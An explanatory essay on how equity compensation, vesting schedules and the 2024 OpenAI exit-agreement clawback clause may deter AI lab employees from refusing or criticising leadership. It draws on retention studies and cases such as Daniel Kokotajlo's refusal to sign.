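# Equity stakes and the willingness of AI lab employees to refuse, as staffs get smaller

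## How AI lab employees hold equity, and the ways they can refuse

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, pay their employees partly in equity, meaning shares of the company or rights that later turn into shares. Technology firms have long done this to attract people they could not afford in cash and to keep them from leaving. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was still private in December 2026 but preparing to list, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

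An employee's stake is the total value of the shares, options and similar rights they hold in their employer. A large stake seems likely to make people less willing to refuse when leadership asks for something they believe to be dangerous or wrong, such as releasing a model that did badly in safety tests. Someone who would give up several million dollars by resigning has a reason to stay that a colleague on salary alone lacks. The size of the staff may matter too. If AI systems took over much of a lab's work and the company kept only a few people with larger stakes, each of them might have more to lose and so be more deterred. Both effects are uncertain, because wealth that the employer can no longer take back also makes it easier to resign.

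### Options, restricted stock units and profit participation units

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a set price, called the exercise price, which the company fixes when it grants the option. The holder gains the difference between the exercise price and the share's later value, which can be very large for early employees of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), while investors in the listing paid $83 a share.

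A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee doesn't have to buy the share, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. The usual condition is that the employee stays at the company, and private companies often also require that the company first list or be sold. For example, Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each received about 2.4 million RSUs in February 2026 and another 537,000 in July. The units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years after the listing, as long as the two still work at the company.

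Earning equity by staying at a company is called vesting. An employee who leaves normally keeps vested equity and loses the rest.

For years, OpenAI gave employees its own instrument, the profit participation unit (PPU). At the time, a nonprofit controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. A PPU gave its holder a share-like right to part of any future profits. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so in practice a PPU was worth what a buyer would pay for it in a sale the company organised. OpenAI has since adopted a more conventional structure, and its employees now hold shares.

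Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff who want cash usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy their shares. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from its employees in August 2026. In June, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) had already put the amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion. A listing, or initial public offering, opens the shares to trading on a stock exchange, where the price is continuously visible to anyone. It normally comes with a lock-up, a period during which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. An employee has liquid wealth, meaning money or holdings that can be sold at once and that the employer no longer controls, only after a sale or the end of the lock-up.

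### The forms of dissent, from cheapest to dearest

Refusal is narrower than dissent, which covers everything from a sceptical question in a meeting to a public resignation. An employee refuses by declining, alone or with others, to do or support what leadership asks, and may go as far as threatening to resign or resigning.

Objecting internally is the least risky way for an employee to refuse. A researcher who tells a manager that a release is premature, or says so on a company channel, normally keeps both job and equity. Any penalty, such as a less favorable performance review or a smaller share grant the next year, comes later and is hard to prove.

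Declining a task is the mildest act that counts as refusal. An engineer may ask to leave a project, or a tester may decline to sign off on a result. The company can often accommodate one such person, but it can also treat the refusal as a failure to do the job and dismiss the employee. Dismissal stops vesting, just as resignation does.

Public criticism is riskier for the employee. Labs bind their staff to confidentiality, and some contracts contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. Effective criticism may also lower the share price, reducing the value of the critic's own stake and those of their colleagues.

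For some employees, reporting to a regulator will be safer than giving an interview to a newspaper, because many countries legally protect people who report breaches of the law, and an authority may keep the reporter's name confidential. But a report can also start an investigation that lasts for years and damages the company far more than an article would. The protection also tends to cover only breaches of the law, and much of what worries employees about advanced AI may be lawful.

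An employee who resigns is certain to lose their salary and unvested equity, whatever effect the departure has on the lab. They also give up any further say inside the company.

A collective threat to resign comes last because of what the signatories would lose if they had to carry it out. Each would lose what a lone resigner loses, and the vested shares they keep would probably fall in value too, since the company would have lost much of its workforce at once. If the threat works, however, they lose almost nothing, and leadership would find it harder to dismiss most of its staff than a single objector. The ranking is therefore rough. An employee who is confident that nearly everyone else will sign may stand to lose less by joining a mass threat than by speaking up alone.

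### Staff refusal as a check on leadership

One reason to treat employees as a check is that executives cannot train, test and release a frontier model by themselves, and the people who can are scarce and expensive to replace. Employees also learn of a problem earlier than regulators or journalists do, and often earlier than the company's directors.

Their formal powers are much weaker, at least at Anthropic. Under the structure set out in the company's listing document, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven cofounders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees receive a special Class E stock, which carries votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects the majority of the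 board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. Staff votes can therefore matter when they align with the founders' votes, but on general matters staff cannot outvote the founders, however many ordinary shares they own. Employees who want to restrain the founders will have to rely mainly on their labour and their knowledge.

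Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial interest in the company so that money would not sway their judgement. But its employees, the other group that might refuse, have a large financial stake in the company.

The check has limits unrelated to equity. If one engineer declines a task, a manager may give it to someone else. Employees who agree with their leaders will not refuse, whatever their shares are worth, so equity can deter only those who would otherwise refuse. Refusal also does not always favour caution, because staff could rebel against a delay that their leaders had ordered for safety reasons.

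### What Anthropic's employees hold

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in its listing at $83 each. At that price, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, the company was worth $1.5 trillion and its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. These figures have travelled widely, and it is worth seeing how they come about. EconoTimes took the numbers of outstanding options and RSUs from Anthropic's final prospectus and multiplied them by the listing price. Split by type of award, the sum looks like this:

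| Award | Shares | Value at $83 | Average per current employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.774 billion | $147.3 billion | $27.8 million |
| RSUs | 1.027 billion | $85.2 billion | $16.1 million |
| Total | 2.801 billion | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |

The total is gross. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, and they would owe tax on top.

It also includes at least $85 billion of unvested equity, more than a third of the total, because none of the RSUs in the count had met their service condition on the day of the listing. Employees would receive that equity only if they stayed. The unvested share is probably higher, because a count of outstanding options usually includes some that have not vested.

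The pool also includes vested options held by former staff, who can often keep them for a time after leaving before exercising them. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, includes both "current and former employees" among the new paper millionaires. Dividing the whole pool by the current headcount therefore credits present employees with some equity that is probably not theirs. However, the pool leaves out shares that employees already own outright, for instance because they exercised their options years ago, and this omission lowers the average.

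*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives a much larger figure, about $433 billion, for employees and cofounders together at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The difference is mostly the cofounders' shares, which Gerut puts at between 231 and 244 million each. Adding those shares to the 2.8 billion in the table and multiplying by $97.17 gives very close to $433 billion. The $232 billion figure is the better starting point for judging whether ordinary staff would refuse. Investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the staff did not gain the larger sum "overnight", contrary to the article's headline.

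Few employees hold close to the average of $44 million. Fore cites an estimate by Hill, an investment firm that specialises in private companies, that 598 employees other than the founders had at least $100 million each. The television network CNBC gave a more cautious figure of 400 or more early hires. Cameron reports Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which would leave about 2,500 of the 5,300 at or below that level. If so, the median employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These are model estimates and may not cleanly separate current from former staff, but the skew is too large for that to change the overall pattern. The skew also fits the average exercise price of $2.91, which suggests that many of the options date from when Anthropic had few employees and was worth a small fraction of its present value.

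Even a correct figure for one person would soon have been out of date. The shares closed at $97.17 but were back at around $88 within days, which cut the value of an average holding by nearly $5 million.

### OpenAI's pay

OpenAI has not gone public, and there is no comparable public count of what its employees hold. Its valuation gives some idea of the scale. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts it at $1.25 trillion in November, compared with the $852 billion that Rahmoune gave in August.

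The accounts of the company's British subsidiary are more informative about pay, though they cover a small office. The subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a short summary of reporting by The Guardian, reports that £87 million went on salaries and £168 million on shares. That is roughly £0.8 million in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person, so about two thirds of the pay in that office came as shares. The combined average had almost doubled in a year. These are the costs of one year, so they reveal little about the stakes that longer-serving employees have built up.

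### Both staffs are growing

The leading labs are growing. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the start of 2024, according to CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). Anthropic has grown faster. Pasricha wrote in *Pro Weekly* that its headcount rose from 85 to 300 in one year, evidently 2023. By the end of September 2026 it was about 5,300.

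A lab with a small staff and very large individual stakes is therefore hypothetical, and the labs are currently moving away from it, but there are still reasons to consider it. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's hiring with a labour market in which more companies were cutting jobs or pausing recruitment, often citing AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems, which is the work its researchers now do. OpenAI is recruiting in legal, policy and global operations as well as in research, and the published totals do not show how many people at either lab train and test the models. That group could shrink for some time while total headcount grew.

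## Unvested equity: what an employee loses by leaving or being dismissed

Because the labs have grown so fast, most of their employees joined recently. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 (GTMnow, 2026, *How Startup Equity Works*), so at least four in five of its staff at the end of September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. Technology companies usually vest equity grants over four years. On that schedule, none of these newer employees would have earned half of their first grant by September, and each would lose the rest by leaving.

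### From grant to forfeiture

A company normally makes an employee's first equity grant at hiring. It sets a value in dollars, converts that into a number of shares at the current price, and fixes a vesting schedule. The number of shares doesn't change afterwards, so if the price rises, each unvested share gains as much as a vested one. An employee who leaves forfeits whatever has not vested.

Suppose a researcher joins a lab with restricted stock units worth $8 million, which vest in 48 equal monthly instalments of about $167,000. After 18 months, $3 million has vested and the researcher would forfeit $5 million by leaving. If the share price has tripled by then, the vested part is worth $9 million and the researcher would forfeit $15 million, nearly twice what the whole grant was worth at hiring. At that share price, another $500,000 vests with each month the researcher stays.

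If the researcher instead had options on $8 million of shares, with an exercise price equal to the share price on the grant date, leaving at an unchanged price would cost only the chance of a later rise. At the tripled price, leaving would cost $10 million, because the researcher would have had to pay $5 million for shares now worth $15 million.

A falling share price weakens the deterrent. At half the original price, the researcher with stock units would forfeit only $2.5 million. Forfeiture may therefore be least effective at keeping people when a company is already in trouble and losing staff. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) describes a bank whose profits suffered from the collapses of two financial firms, Archegos and Greensill Capital. Senior bankers who had nothing to do with the losses left, and then others left in droves because "nobody wanted to be the last man standing."

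### Refresher grants

With a single grant, the cost of leaving would shrink every month unless the share price rose, and after four years it would be zero. Companies prevent this by making further awards, called refresher grants, usually once a year. Each has its own vesting schedule. The table continues the example at a constant share price and adds a $2 million refresher at the end of every year, also vesting over four years. It shows the balances just after each refresher.

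| Time at the company | Unvested, first grant only | Unvested, with refreshers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $6 million | $8 million |
| 2 years | $4 million | $7.5 million |
| 3 years | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| 4 years | $0 | $5 million |

From the fourth year on, the unvested balance falls from $5 million just after a refresher to $3 million just before the next one, so an employee who leaves always forfeits at least $3 million. Waiting for the next vesting date can also delay a departure. At the chipmaker Nvidia, shares vested about every three months. Adnan Boz twice put off leaving the company to wait for the next vesting date before he left in 2023 to found his own, according to 快科技's *英伟达员工抛弃“金手铐”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site.

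The company can usually choose the size of a refresher grant, so a manager who resents an employee's objection can recommend $1 million instead of $2 million.

### Vesting cliffs at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Many schedules begin with a cliff, a minimum period of service before any equity vests. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the common form, in which the first 25% of the grant vests after a year. With a one-year cliff, the researcher in the example would keep none of the grant if they lost the job after 11 months, but would keep $2 million if they lost it a month later.

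OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg, 2025) adds that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first equity vested.

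That reasoning comes close to an admission that unvested equity makes people cautious. Simo was probably thinking of ambitious projects rather than refusals, and Nusca attributes the change to competition for staff. Still, a new employee who objects to a release gets the same protection as one whose experiment fails. The protection is small because OpenAI ended only the cliff. Vesting continues, although Bloomberg's headline suggests otherwise. Without a cliff, the researcher who lost the job after 11 months would keep about $1.8 million and forfeit about $6.2 million.

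The change matters most to people who leave early. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and kept about $700,000 in shares. Ho would have kept none under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI used until April 2025. Ho left to start a company, not in protest, but within a day was publicly warning former colleagues that the labs were overvalued.

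According to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, the company still had a six-month cliff in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left two months before any equity would have vested. On a four-year schedule, staying those two months would have secured an eighth of the grant. Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", so losing the equity at least made Coxon's warning more credible.

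Coxon's resignation shows that forfeiture does not deter everyone, even when a short wait would have avoided part of it. But Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear. Mills also points out that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. People who wait for a vesting date attract no attention, so public resignations are a poor guide to how many are waiting.

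### Deferred pay as a bond

Economists have a theory of why an employer would hold back pay in this way. Gary Becker and George Stigler gave an early version in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which asks how to keep police officers and other enforcers honest. They proposed that an officer pay an entrance fee about as large as the potential gain from corruption. The officer would earn a yearly return on the fee as extra salary and get it back as a pension after an honest career. An officer dismissed for taking bribes would forfeit it. The fee works as a bond, which is money put up to guarantee good conduct.

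Edward Lazear applied the idea to ordinary careers in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979). A company can pay people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. Young workers in effect lend the company money, which they recover only by staying and working well. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz showed that an employer can get a similar result without holding back any pay. It pays more than the worker could expect elsewhere, and unemployment keeps a dismissed worker from quickly finding an equally good job.

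In a simplified form, the theories share one condition. Let *e* be what a worker gains by shirking, *p* the probability that the employer notices and dismisses them, and *L* what they lose on dismissal. The worker will not shirk if

*p* × *L* ≥ *e*

Unvested equity raises *L*. The venture investor Fred Wilson argues in the AVC blog post *Golden Handcuffs* that employees must earn a four-year option grant by performance as well as time, and that someone who does not perform "should understand the vesting is at risk."

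The same condition applies when the employer wants something harmful. Let *c* be the loss, in conscience or reputation, that an employee would suffer by carrying out an instruction they believe to be dangerous, and let *p* now be the probability that refusing leads to dismissal. An employee who cares about nothing else will comply if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Becker and Stigler wanted a bond that would keep officers faithful to the public, but a lab's unvested equity ties its employees to the company, which helps the public only as long as the company's instructions are good. A vesting schedule increases what employees stand to lose by refusing, even if the company adopted it only to stop competitors from poaching its staff.

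People who shirk try to hide it, so the employer has to catch them, whereas someone who openly refuses a task has already told the employer. In that case, *p* depends on how the company chooses to respond. The original model still applies to a researcher who quietly works slowly on a project they disapprove of, and who is safe as long as nobody notices.

Equity is also an unusual bond because the market determines its size, whereas Becker and Stigler matched the fee to the employee's temptation to cheat. If a lab grants a researcher $8 million in equity to stay for four years, a rising share price may increase what the researcher would forfeit to $15 million, far more than the lab thought necessary when it made the offer.

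Shapiro and Stiglitz's emphasis on the next job applies here too, because a competing lab that wants the researcher can offer a new grant to replace the forfeited one. This would reduce *L* a good deal for someone who objects to a particular employer. The people with the most general objections, such as those who believe that all the frontier labs are moving too fast, may face the largest losses, because the universities, charities and government bodies where they might prefer to work can seldom replace millions of dollars in equity.

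A known weakness of the theory is that the employer can cheat, saving money by dismissing people shortly before it has to pay them. In Lazear's account, the main restraint is the company's reputation. A lab that did this often would find it hard to recruit. OpenAI's stated reason for ending its cliff suggests that some new employees worried about being dismissed this way.

### What happens to quitting when equity vests

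It is hard to measure whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs. Companies may lengthen vesting when their executives are getting good offers elsewhere, and people who don't mind waiting may choose employers with longer vesting. Either could hide the effect, and several early studies of executives found no link between unvested equity and departures.

Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, avoided the problem by using a change in American accounting rules. FAS 123-R, adopted in December 2004, required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the expense on old options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. As a result, the average chief executive's options vested 19 months sooner, and a departing chief executive could keep an extra $0.8 million worth,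 about a year's equity pay.

The deadline for releasing options early depended on the month a firm's fiscal year ended, which firms had chosen long before and for other reasons. Jochem and colleagues could therefore compare firms that faced the deadline in 2005 with those that faced it in 2006. The two groups had similar departure rates beforehand. Departures then rose first in the 2005 group and a year later in the 2006 group. A one-standard-deviation increase in the fraction of options that a firm released early raised the rate of voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. Among top executives more broadly, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

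This is strong evidence that forfeiture keeps executives in place. As the theory predicts, the effect was larger for chief executives whose unvested options were worth more and would otherwise have taken longer to vest. In a 2015 draft, which put the rise among chief executives at 6% to 19%, Jochem and colleagues also checked outside directors, who held little unvested equity, and found no change in their turnover. They caution that the size of the effect applies to firms whose decision depended on the deadline. Chief executives are also an unusual group, though lab researchers, like them, are well paid and much in demand. The sum involved was modest compared with the example above, where $5 million is two and a half years of equity pay.

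Evidence on ordinary employees points the same way, with an important qualification. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The option to quit*, tracked turnover at companies' individual workplaces after large option grants to a broad group of staff. These options typically vest in three years. Turnover fell by about 2% of employment a year in the year of the grant and the two years after it. If a firm loses 20% of its workers a year and half of them hold options, that is a fifth of the departures among option holders. The fall appeared only where the stock market had done well since the grant. This makes it more likely that the options caused it, because options give employees little reason to stay when share prices are down.

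Turnover rose again the following year, when the options had probably vested. Aldatmaz and colleagues calculate that this rise reversed 87% of the earlier reduction on average, and conclude that option plans delay departures rather than prevent them.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, studied individual employees whose vesting dates were close to random. Shortly after vesting, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than expected from a smooth pattern of departures. Employees who waited for vesting delayed leaving by three to five months. The effect appeared only in voluntary departures, so it reflects employees choosing when to go rather than the company choosing when to dismiss them.

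A delay of a few months may matter at an AI lab. An employee who has decided to resign over a forthcoming model, but waits for the next vesting date, may still be working there when the company releases it. The resignation would then come too late to put pressure on leadership over that release. However, most people in these studies presumably left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer. Someone who thinks their work could contribute to a catastrophe has a stronger reason to go and may be less willing to wait, as Coxon was.

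### Objecting without leaving

These studies measure whether employees leave, not whether they stay silent, and an employee who stays for the money can still object. Resigning forfeits the unvested equity, while objecting forfeits it only if the company responds by dismissing the employee. For a researcher with $5 million unvested, a 2% chance of dismissal means an expected loss of $100,000, which many people with strong convictions would accept. A 50% chance means an expected loss of $2.5 million. The same equity may therefore have little effect on whether a researcher argues in a meeting and a very large effect on whether they refuse to train a model.

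Many employees have objected without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion within the frontier companies, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy. Many of these people probably had large amounts of unvested equity. However, campaigning for policy changes is a fairly safe form of dissent, especially when leadership has similar views, and we can't infer from it whether the same employees would refuse an assignment.

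Forfeiture may even encourage employees to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to try to improve it. An employee who cannot afford to leave for another two years has good reason to care how the lab behaves in the meantime. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave, and unvested equity makes leaving less likely. Companies know which employees would lose equity by resigning. Pave, which provides data on pay, has a guide to using unvested balances to identify employees who may leave, and a manager could use the same figures to identify employees whose threats to resign are probably empty.

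Others will neither leave nor object. Wilson describes unhappy employees who stay only to collect their equity, known as "resting and vesting", and recommends managing performance more closely and reassigning or dismissing those who do not perform. This is reasonable advice about idleness, but it also raises the chance of dismissal for anyone whose refusal a manager can describe as poor performance. That risk will be greater for employees the company can easily replace. Having $5 million in unvested equity may therefore deter them from refusing, while a researcher who is hard to replace might refuse with the same amount at stake and keep the job.

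## Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

When a company takes back or cancels vested equity, lawyers call it a clawback. Companies normally cannot do this once an employee has left, but until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned.

A clawback puts more money at risk than forfeiture alone. In the earlier example, a researcher who left after 18 months at an unchanged share price would forfeit $5 million and keep $3 million. If the company could also cancel the vested part, the whole $8 million would be at risk. A company that can cancel vested equity also keeps leverage over former employees for as long as they own it, whereas the threat of forfeiture ends the day they leave.

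### The terms OpenAI asked people to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described the exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on May 17, 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had just resigned. They had led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike's first announcement was only "I resigned", and outsiders wondered whether the company had forced the two out or they were protesting against a secret project. Former employees might have known, but they were not talking.

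OpenAI's exit agreement explained much of the silence from former employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which for many meant millions of dollars in profit participation units.

Five days later Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under OpenAI's separation letter, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause. In return for signing, employees received only the units they had already earned.

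Some people had far less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature before the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most former employees gave in. One who held out and hired a lawyer received a different threat, exclusion from future tender offers.

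The incorporation papers of the holding company that managed the equity repeated the 60-day rule and also allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". An engineer who had no plans to leave but was dismissed for refusing a task could therefore have lost vested equity as well as unvested.

The clause probably deterred few people from refusing while they worked at OpenAI, because most seem not to have known about it. Employees tended to assume, as most technology workers do, that their vested equity was theirs for good. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual". The clause gave the company leverage mainly when employees left, when a representative explained the terms and set a deadline.

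A company can also try to buy silence with equity that an employee has not yet earned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said in a podcast interview that he lost the job shortly before his vesting cliff, when he would have received almost $1 million of equity. By his account, OpenAI offered him that equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. The temptation was much the same as for someone with vested units, but OpenAI was offering something he did not already own, which is closer to an ordinary severance deal.

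### What the executives knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not people signed. He also said he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

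The leaked documents make these accounts harder to believe, because the executives' signatures are on them:

| Document | Relevant terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in return for units already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
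| Incorporation papers, April 10, 2023 | Power to cancel vested units and to decide who may sell | Sam Altman |

Altman may have missed a few clauses in a long document he signed, since chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers have drafted. Kwon's position is more awkward because the letter he signed plainly stated the 60-day requirement. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, the company sent an apology from Kwon that did not answer the question.

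Some former employees did not accept Altman's account. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew about the exit terms.

If the executives really did not know, the episode is worrying in a different way, because it would mean that a company could threaten its former employees for about five years without its leaders deciding to do so.

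### The release of former staff

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI sent former employees a memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its main promise, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed an agreement. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

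A mutual clause binds the company as well as the employee. Treating it separately is defensible, because neither side can cancel it alone. But ordinary employees signed a standard form, and mutual clauses are more common in agreements that senior people negotiate. The exception for mutual clauses may therefore have kept silent some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders behaved.

The memo was a unilateral promise, not a new contract, but a court might still hold OpenAI to it, especially if a former employee had relied on it by speaking out. Several people publicly confirmed that they had received it. OpenAI made no equally firm promise about tender offers, so former employees who still held units had some reason to stay cautious.

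### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and worked on forecasts of AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers and told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

Kokotajlo expected this to cost him most of what his family owned. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald, while Time gives about $2 million. In an online forum discussion started by the user simeon_c about compensating him, he estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If $1.7 million was 85%, the family would have had about $300,000 left.

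His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. He told the forum that he did not yet know what he wanted to say. He was also unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

The encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* records that by May 2024 Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still had his vested equity. This doesn't show that the threat was always empty, because OpenAI abandoned the policy on May 23, before his deadline could have passed. The paperwork gave him 60 days, and 60 days from any date in April runs to at least May 31.

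The secrecy depended on nearly everyone signing, so one person who refused could do a great deal to end it. Those who had signed could not admit that the agreement existed, but he could confirm publicly what OpenAI had asked of him, and Piper cites him by name. OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of that article.

### How a threat works without enforcement

OpenAI said in its defence that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but we can't infer much from it about whether the threat worked, because a company only needs to carry out a threat against people who defy it, and most people signed. Cancelling a critic's equity would also have looked terrible and invited a lawsuit, so the company had good reason to hope it would never have to do so.

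What matters to a departing employee is how likely cancellation seems. Let *V* be the value of the vested equity, *q* the probability that the company would cancel it, and *s* the amount the employee would pay to remain free to speak. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will sign if

*q* × *V* > *s*

With $1.7 million at stake and a 10% chance of cancellation, the expected loss is $170,000. Few people would pay that much for the right to post occasional criticism online, particularly if they had no specific criticism in mind.

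The average loss understates how strongly the clause deters an employee whose family has most of its wealth in the company. Economists often assume that each halving of wealth hurts equally, however rich the person is. On that assumption, a 10% chance of losing 85% of everything is as bad as a certain loss of about 17%. For a family with $2 million in total, that is roughly $345,000, or twice the average loss. For someone with the same equity and another $10 million elsewhere, the equivalent certain loss is about $180,000.

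The amount at stake can also grow after someone leaves. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024 and at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Newly issued shares will have diluted the older ones, but a former employee who kept the units would probably have far more to lose than on the day they signed. If the 2024 terms had remained in force, the company's hold over early employees would have strengthened without any new agreement.

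Because the clause was secret, most employees learned of it only when they left, so they could not take it into account when they accepted the job. Those who had signed couldn't easily find one another, share a lawyer or compare the answers they had received. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee working on AI policy who never criticised OpenAI thought well of the company or had signed a promise not to criticise it.

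We still don't know how much criticism the clause suppressed. Many former employees would have stayed quiet anyway because they liked the company, wanted to avoid a public quarrel or had other confidentiality duties. The clause didn't silence everyone, since Leike publicly explained his concerns about OpenAI's safety culture within days of resigning.

simeon_c suggested that charitable funders repay people like Kokotajlo for some of what they give up. Compensation of this kind reduces *V* for anyone who expects to receive it. Another participant in the discussion preferred to fund a lawsuit, since a ruling that OpenAI could not cancel the units would reduce *q* for every former employee at once, including those who would never ask for money. The lawsuit seems the better use of funds if it is likely to succeed. The withdrawal of the policy meant that nobody had to find out.

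### The "right to warn" letter

Some employees still feared retaliation after the memo. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. All four of the current ones and two of the former ones signed anonymously, although OpenAI had promised less than two weeks earlier not to cancel vested equity. That promise did not protect current employees' jobs or unvested equity.

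The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. The first was that a company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover clawbacks, and also a company that let people keep their shares but stopped them from selling. Under the second, companies would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Companies should also support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.

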